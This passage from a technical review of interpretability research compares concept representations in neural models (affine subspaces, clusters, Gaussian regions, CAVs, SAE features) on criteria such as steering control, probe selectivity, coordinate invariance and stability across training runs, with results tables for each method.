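An analyst could also treat the offset as one more direction. The linear subspace spanned by L and b contains every point of the affine subspace and many others. The affine version adds a restriction on where to sample. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) represents a concept's subspace by a linear projection, so the subspace always includes the origin. By itself, such a subspace doesn't specify where in it the concept's examples lie.

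The test with random variation is harder to interpret on the larger models, where it scored between 0.31 and 0.63. The researchers suggest that the centroid alone may be insufficient there and that the directions matter too, but the random changes in thousands of dimensions seem to have garbled the text. Its fluency was only 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen, while every affine method scored at least 1.56, so we can learn little about the centroid from these scores. Moving activations to the centroid itself, with no variation, would test exclusivity more cleanly.

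*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is probably an earlier version of MAxBench, though the MAxBench paper doesn't cite it. Both papers represent multinomial concepts as affine subspaces with an optional offset, measure precision and recall, and steer by sampling points. The ICML paper therefore shouldn't count as independent support for affine subspaces. Nor should it count as a second confirmation of the ten-method comparison or the finding about offsets, since its abstract mentions neither.

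### A curve through the days of the week

Spline fitting starts by averaging the activations for each day of the week. It reduces the seven averages to a few dimensions with PCA and joins them in order with a smooth closed curve, so that Sunday connects back to Monday. The researchers then steer towards random points on the curve. The main comparison uses this method only for days of the week. The table shows MAxBench scores for this concept on the three larger models.

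| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, all seven days | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| Curve, some days missing | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| Affine subspaces | 1.70–1.72 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.76–1.84 |
| MFA | 1.55 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| Difference in means | 0.55 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Prompting | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The curve had the best score on Gemma-3-27B, ahead of even prompting, when it used all seven days, but the affine methods had to work without some of them. Under the same restriction, the curve tied with the best affine method on that model and scored below all five on the other two models.

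A flat shape may do so well because a two-dimensional affine subspace can contain the whole weekday circle. Samples spread evenly around the circle's centre should point towards each day about equally often. The curve also specifies that the days lie on the ring and not inside it, but the test only checks which days the answers mention. A curve might have a clearer advantage in moving a model gradually from one day to the next, which MAxBench doesn't measure.

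### One Gaussian region per concept

MFA's results varied more than any other method's. It came close to the affine subspaces on Gemma-3-1B and slightly beat them on Qwen, where its concept score of 1.34 was well above their 0.94–1.01. On Gemma-3-27B and Llama, it did worse than the difference in means.

The setup puts MFA at a disadvantage. For each concept, Appapogu and colleagues calculate each region's responsibility for examples with and without the concept, and keep only the region with the largest difference. Shafran and colleagues had found that broad concepts usually span several neighbouring regions. One region out of 9,000 may cover only part of a concept, such as some kinds of animal, or miss it almost completely.

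The scores fit this explanation. MFA's category diversity was between 0.56 and 0.72, compared with 0.69 to 0.84 for affine subspaces. On Llama, its region for animals produced 64 animals that weren't in the dataset, the most of any method, but its regions for countries and vehicles produced only 4 new countries and 3 new vehicles. A good region can generalize well beyond the examples used to choose it. Much of the variation in MFA's scores may come from how well the chosen region matches the concept.

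Two other features of the setup may matter. First, the researchers trained the mixtures on activations from every token of general text, but took the concept examples from the position just before the relevant word. Regions that group activations by the current word may not help much with predicting the next one. Second, they sampled from the chosen region as if it were any other affine subspace, with a spread based on the lengths of activations in general. This ignores how far the region extends, which is a large part of what distinguishes a Gaussian region from a flat subspace.

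MAxBench therefore compares affine subspaces with a single region of an MFA rather than the full mixture. A fairer test would sample from several regions in proportion to their share of the concept's examples and use each region's own spread.

### Separate steering vectors for each cluster

Clusters can also determine which vector to add. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way in a method called SPS. A model that attempts a problem several times often repeats the same unsuccessful approach. SPS steers it towards more useful next steps, using vectors that depend on the model's current activation.

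SPS prepares its vectors in advance from 200 mathematics problems:

1. Let the model solve the problems, and find the points between reasoning steps where it is least certain of the next token. SPS uses roughly the most uncertain 20%.
2. Generate 32 possible next steps at each of these points, remove near-duplicates, and have GPT-5.6 label which ones make progress.
3. Average the activations of the steps that make no progress, and subtract this from the activation of each step that does. The result is a set of difference vectors for that point.
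4. Cluster the activations recorded just before the steps into 8 or 10 regions, depending on the model.
5. Within each region, cluster the difference vectors into four to eight groups, and scale the average of each group to length 1.

When the model becomes uncertain on a new problem, SPS finds the region with the nearest centroid and picks one of that region's vectors at random. It adds this vector to the activations throughout the next step. The strength ranges from 0.5 to 1 and rises with the uncertainty. Keeping several vectors per region is meant to preserve different ways of making progress, and choosing among them at random makes repeated attempts more varied.

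The main measure is the share of problems a model solves at least once in four attempts. On Qwen3-4B, the average over nine benchmarks was 80.0% with SPS, 74.1% with ordinary sampling, and 76.7% with the best rival method, which raises the randomness of uncertain tokens. SPS also had the highest averages on models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Some of the largest gains come from contests with only 30 problems, where each extra problem solved adds 3.3 percentage points.

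None of these competing methods steers with a single vector, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clusters contribute. Two variants of SPS give a better indication. In one, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the regions, so that the model received vectors meant for a different kind of state. This reduced the success rate by up to 5.04% in relative terms, more than any other change they tested. In the other, they replaced each region's set of vectors with their sum, which also reduced performance.

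The shuffling test is good evidence that the right vector depends on where the activation lies. But a vector from the wrong region may do harm, so the loss from shuffling could be larger than the gain from using region-specific vectors instead of one shared vector. The second variant keeps the regions but removes the random choice between vectors, which could reduce the variety of the four attempts. There is no comparison with a version that makes the same random choice from a set of vectors but ignores regions, so the benefit of clustering the model's states remains unmeasured.

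## Criteria for comparing clusters with concept vectors

On Llama-3.1-8B, MFA was better than SAEs at isolating a city's continent but worse at steering in MAxBench. Such rankings depend on the criterion and on how researchers measure it. The table lists nine criteria, a common way to measure each, and the main reason the measurement can favour either clusters or concept vectors.

| Criterion | Definition | Common measure | How it can favour one side |
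|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling new examples of the concept from everything else | Accuracy on examples not used for fitting | Hyperplanes miss concepts in several places; curved boundaries can fit concepts the model never uses |
| Use by the model | Later layers rely on the represented information | Swap it between two runs and check the output | Swapping a large part of the activation carries other information along; a small part may miss some of the concept |
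| Control | Changing the activation makes the output express the concept | Ratings of concept and fluency | Adding suits vectors; moving to a point suits centroids |
| Coverage | Including all of the concept's values or sub-concepts | Diversity of steered outputs | Two-valued concepts hide what a single direction leaves out |
| Combination | Separating concepts that occur together | Recovery of known parts from artificial data | Data made by adding vectors favours vectors; data drawn from separate groups favours clusters |
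| Stability | Repeated fits give the same result | Refit with new examples, random seeds and sizes | Labels fix what a vector stands for; unlabelled clusters have to be found again each time |
| Coordinates | The result survives a rescaling or rotation of the activations | Transform the activations and refit | Stretching changes distances but not linear separability |
| Labels and computing cost | Examples, time and memory required | Count them | Vectors are cheap for a known concept; clustering can find unknown ones |
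| Ease of understanding | People can tell what each part represents | Odd-one-out and labelling tests | Methods with few parts score well even if they leave out a lot |

Experiments on individual methods can measure most of these criteria directly. It is harder for such experiments to show whether a flexible classifier has found something the model uses, whether a cluster depends on the choice of coordinates, and whether another run would find the same cluster.

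### Probe capacity and control tasks

A probe is a classifier trained on activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect the probe's capacity more than how the model represents the concept.

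They measured this capacity with a control task. In the real task, a probe reads activations from ELMo, an early language model, and assigns each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be an adverb. The only way to learn these labels is to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

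selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

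The same doubt applies to concept activation regions (CARs), which were more accurate than CAVs. For the MNIST experiment, a suitable control would divide the ten digits at random into two groups of five and treat each group as a concept like "has a loop". By the counting formula behind Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can produce 764 of the 1,024 possible labellings of ten points in the five dimensions of the network's last hidden layer, if the points have no special alignment. A curved boundary can produce all of them. CARs would therefore probably separate some random groups that CAVs can't, and part of their higher accuracy on real concepts may come from this flexibility.

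But low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe has found nothing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but has a single label in the control, so the best strategy for the control is to memorize the labels of the training words and guess the most frequent label for any other word.

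*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps a probe learn random labels. If that were true, the probe should learn the labels equally well from any activations.

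This objection matters for clusters because many of MFA's narrow regions contain one word in different contexts. An analyst who gave each region its most common label would do well on the control task for those words, even though the regions reflect how the activations are arranged. Control tasks based on word identity therefore penalize any representation organized by word.

One alternative is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. It increases with the probe's mistakes and with how hard the task is to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses this measure and reports that it doesn't require the tuning that selective probes need.

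Researchers still use control tasks, often designing them for the problem at hand. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Because the labels come from interventions, the probes predict a causal effect and not just a property of the text.

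### What interventions add

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation encodes a property. But the model may never use it, and Lee and colleagues argue that claiming it does requires an intervention. If moving an activation into a curved region reliably changes the output as predicted, that result is a good answer to the complaint about capacity. Lee and colleagues also warn that researchers who never try non-linear methods can't rule out that those methods would work better.

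Interventions can also mislead. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but the output depends only on the second coordinate, which is 0 for every real input. An example with the concept is then (1, 0), and one without it is (−1, 0). Replacing the first example's component along the direction (1, 1) with the second's gives (0, −1). This changes the output as if the model used the concept, although the model never uses it on real inputs.

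Moving the activation to the centroid of the examples without the concept, (−1, 0), correctly leaves the output unchanged, as does subtracting the difference in means, (2, 0). The false result comes from a direction that leads away from all real activations. A method that searches for directions with the right effect, as DAS does, could select such a direction. Checking that altered activations still resemble real ones can catch this. Centroids have a different weakness. Moving an activation to one also erases the rest of the activation, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

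### Distances depend on the coordinates

K-means groups activations by distance, so stretching one coordinate can change its clusters. For example, k-means could divide the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), into two clusters. It tries to minimize the total squared distance from the points to their clusters' centroids.

| Grouping | Original cost | Cost after doubling the first coordinate |
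|---|---|---|
| By height (bottom pair and top pair) | 4 × 1² = 4 | 4 × 2² = 16 |
| By width (left pair and right pair) | 4 × 1.5² = 9 | 4 × 1.5² = 9 |

The cheapest clusters form by height at first and by width after the change. A linear classifier can separate either property throughout. A horizontal line at 1.5 always separates the points by height, and a vertical line separates them by width if it moves from 1 to 2 along with the points. In general, if an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into h′ = Ah, the classifier w·h + b becomes w′·h′ + b with

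w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

and gives every example the same score as before.

This stretching can occur without changing what a network computes. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect on the rest of the network, but k-means may find different clusters. A common precaution is to rescale each coordinate to the same variance. In the example, this turns the rectangle into a square, where the points in both groupings have a total squared distance of 4 from their cluster centers, so k-means does not favor either grouping.

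Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about a representation should state which changes of coordinates leave it the same. In mathematics, a group is a set of changes that one can combine and undo, and its action is what they do to the activations. The paper compares three groups, each contained in the one before:

- **Affine changes** combine any invertible linear map with a shift. They preserve the dimensions of subspaces and whether points lie on a line.
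- **Similarities** allow only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling. They also preserve angles and the order of distances.
- **Isometries** exclude scaling as well, so they preserve the distances themselves.

A claim about activations is stronger if it holds under more changes of coordinates. Linear separability is stronger in this sense than k-means clustering, because all affine changes preserve it, while k-means clusters are guaranteed to be preserved only under similarities. Uniform scaling, for example, preserves the clusters because multiplying all activations by s multiplies every grouping's sum of squared distances by s², so the grouping with the smallest sum stays the same.

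The best fit of a Gaussian mixture with unrestricted covariances gives the same groups after any affine change to the data, because the covariances can change with it. MFA has only part of this invariance. Its noise has a separate variance for each dimension, which can absorb the stretching of single coordinates, but a rotation generally mixes the noise across dimensions, which a diagonal noise matrix can't represent. Since MFA's training starts from k-means centroids, the fitted result may also depend on the coordinates in other ways.

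Many tools for concept vectors also depend on coordinates. When a matrix A changes the coordinates, a difference in means d becomes Ad, whereas a classifier's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. If both vectors are (1, 1), their cosine similarity is 1. Doubling the first coordinate turns d into (2, 1) and w into (0.5, 1), which lowers their similarity to 0.8. The similarity of 0.80 between the two honesty vectors on Qwen therefore partly reflects the coordinates used to measure it. Yao and colleagues add that trained probes depend on distances because of the usual penalty on large weights, and SAEs do because they minimize reconstruction error.

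Centroids computed from labelled examples don't have this problem. If an affine map is applied to the activations, their average moves by the same map, and so does a point halfway between an activation and the average. The problem arises when an analyst uses distance to find a cluster's members or to assign new activations to it.

How much this matters depends on where in the network the analyst looks. In attention, vectors called queries and keys determine how strongly tokens attend to each other. In ordinary attention, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing the model's output. Distances between keys, and k-means clusters of keys, are therefore not properties of the function that the model computes. Changing the queries and keys in this way doesn't affect the residual stream, the running total that most language-model studies use,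 so it gives no reason to reject clusters there. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, but argue that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### Labelled and unlabelled stability

Stability depends more on whether a method uses labels than on whether it produces a cluster or a vector. With labelled examples, a centroid is an average. A difference-in-means vector is the difference between two such averages, so if the samples are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs. The concept's centroid is therefore at least as stable as the vector computed from it.

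CAVs also become stable as the number of random examples N grows, but their stability still depends on the fitting method. At N = 300, the total variance is about 0.50 for a support vector classifier trained with hinge loss, 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.03 for difference in means, according to curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to results from one ResNet-50 layer. These figures are comparable only if the vectors have similar lengths.

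TCAV scores can remain unstable even when the vectors become stable, as *α-TCAV* (2026) also notes. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Averaging makes the score repeatable for one set of concept examples, but it can't remove differences between sets. They cite earlier work in which different datasets for the same concept gave CAVs with low cosine similarity.

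Without labels, the algorithm has to find the groups first. If k-means starts from the centroids (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5) in the original rectangle, it assigns the left pair of points to one and the right pair to the other. The centroids don't move, so it stops with a sum of squared distances of 9, even though another grouping would give 4. Real data can have many such stopping points. Even so, in the comparison of image classifiers, k-means centroids changed less between subsets of the data than the atoms of PCA or NMF did.

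Results also vary with the number of clusters. Shafran and colleagues found that larger mixtures had more narrow regions but didn't consistently steer better, so the regions that represent a concept can change without becoming more useful. If a larger mixture splits "films" into "horror" and "comedy", its result is compatible with the smaller mixture's, but if it moves half of the horror films into a region about books, the results conflict, which suggests instability. To tell these cases apart, an analyst could take pairs of activations that the larger mixture groups together and check whether the smaller one does too. Repeating the fit with a different seed and the same number of regions would test whether the method is stable when that number is fixed.

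### SAE features across seeds

Several studies have found that SAE features also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. Training on more text reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further.

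The result depends heavily on the type of SAE. The SAE in the main experiment kept the 64 strongest entries for each activation. An older type, which instead penalizes the total strength of the entries, had under 1% unstable features and about 80% stable ones, but reconstructed activations less accurately. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active entries, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. It also reports that six statistics from a single run can be used to predict which features will be stable, with an AUROC of 0.87.

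Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions changed. To show how this can happen, they built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. SAEs from different runs recovered the same plane but represented it with different directions. The loadings of an MFA region have a similar ambiguity.

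Comparing SAE features one by one therefore understates how much two runs agree. The unstable features also matter less, since removing four times as many of them still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones. Stability is also a useful check on interpretability scores. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

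### Adjectives and human categories

If SAE features combine by simple addition, "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and gain those of "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They used the same sentence template throughout and compared the features active on the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features became inactive, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

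The result weakens one argument for vectors, since a dictionary of directions doesn't guarantee that concepts combine neatly. But it concerns which features the SAE's encoder switches on, and the activation itself could still be a sum of concept vectors. Many of the lost features had fallen close to zero rather than being strongly suppressed, so small changes may have pushed them below their thresholds.

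Bolik and colleagues also compared SAE features with human categories such as "bird". They clustered words by the overlap between their active features, and separately by the cosine similarity of their activations. In many of the settings they tested, the best clusters from activations matched human categories better than the best clusters from SAE features. Neither measure captured typicality well, such as the fact that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. So features that people can interpret individually don't necessarily group words the way people do.

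### Results by criterion

The first table below covers directions and flat subspaces, and the second covers clusters and regions. A dash means the studies discussed so far give no result, though other studies may. The entries for coordinates follow from the definitions of the methods, not from experiments.

Most figures come from different experiments, so they can't be compared directly. The exceptions are the detection scores for CAVs and CARs, the detection scores for SAEs and k-means, the accuracies on swaps, the MAxBench scores, and the R² scores for combination.

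| Criterion | CAV or difference in means | SAE | Linear or affine subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 87% on bird attributes | 81% on objects in collages | – |
| Use by the model | – | 56–72% on swaps | 64–92% on swaps (DAS) |
| Control (MAxBench, out of 2) | 0.74–1.14 (difference in means) | 0.89–1.25 | 1.17–1.59 |
| Coverage | Diversity of 1.42 out of 2 on Gemma-3-1B | Spread years over many entries | Diversity of 1.49–1.55 out of 2 on Gemma-3-1B |
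| Combination | – | R² of 0.53 on artificial sums | R² of 0.93–0.97 for sums of subspaces |
| Stability | Variance falls as 1/N; TCAV scores may not settle | 30% of features shared (Llama 3 8B); 52% stable (GPT-2) | Unstable SAE features span similar subspaces in each run |
| Coordinates | Separability survives affine changes | Training objective survives isometries | Subspace dimension survives affine changes |
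| Labels and cost | Labels; time grows with N | No labels for training | Labels for most methods |
| Ease of understanding | – | 0.29 of the decomposition | – |

| Criterion | K-means | CAR | LoCE | NLMCD | MFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 77% on objects in collages | 89% on bird attributes | Mask overlap of 0.55–0.77 on the fitted images | – | – |
| Use by the model | Removing a centroid's direction changed confidence by 0.31 | – | – | – | 60–86% on swaps |
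| Control (MAxBench, out of 2) | – | – | – | – | 0.84–1.40 |
| Coverage | Split ocean surfaces into three concepts | – | Separated near and distant cars | Typically left over half of tokens unclustered | 61% of regions had a close neighbour with the same theme |
| Combination | – | – | – | – | R² of 0.38 on artificial sums; 0.88 after repair |
| Stability | Atoms changed by 0.04–0.08 between data subsets | Variance falls roughly as 1/N | – | – | – |
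| Coordinates | Survives similarities | Survives isometries | – | Survives rotation and uniform scaling | Best fit survives stretching of single coordinates |
| Labels and cost | No labels; 7 minutes for 500,000 tokens | Labels; time grows with N² | A hand-drawn mask per image | No labels; about 100,000 tokens at a time | No labels; 100 million activations |
| Ease of understanding | 99% on odd-one-out tests (ACE) | – | – | – | 0.96 of the decomposition |
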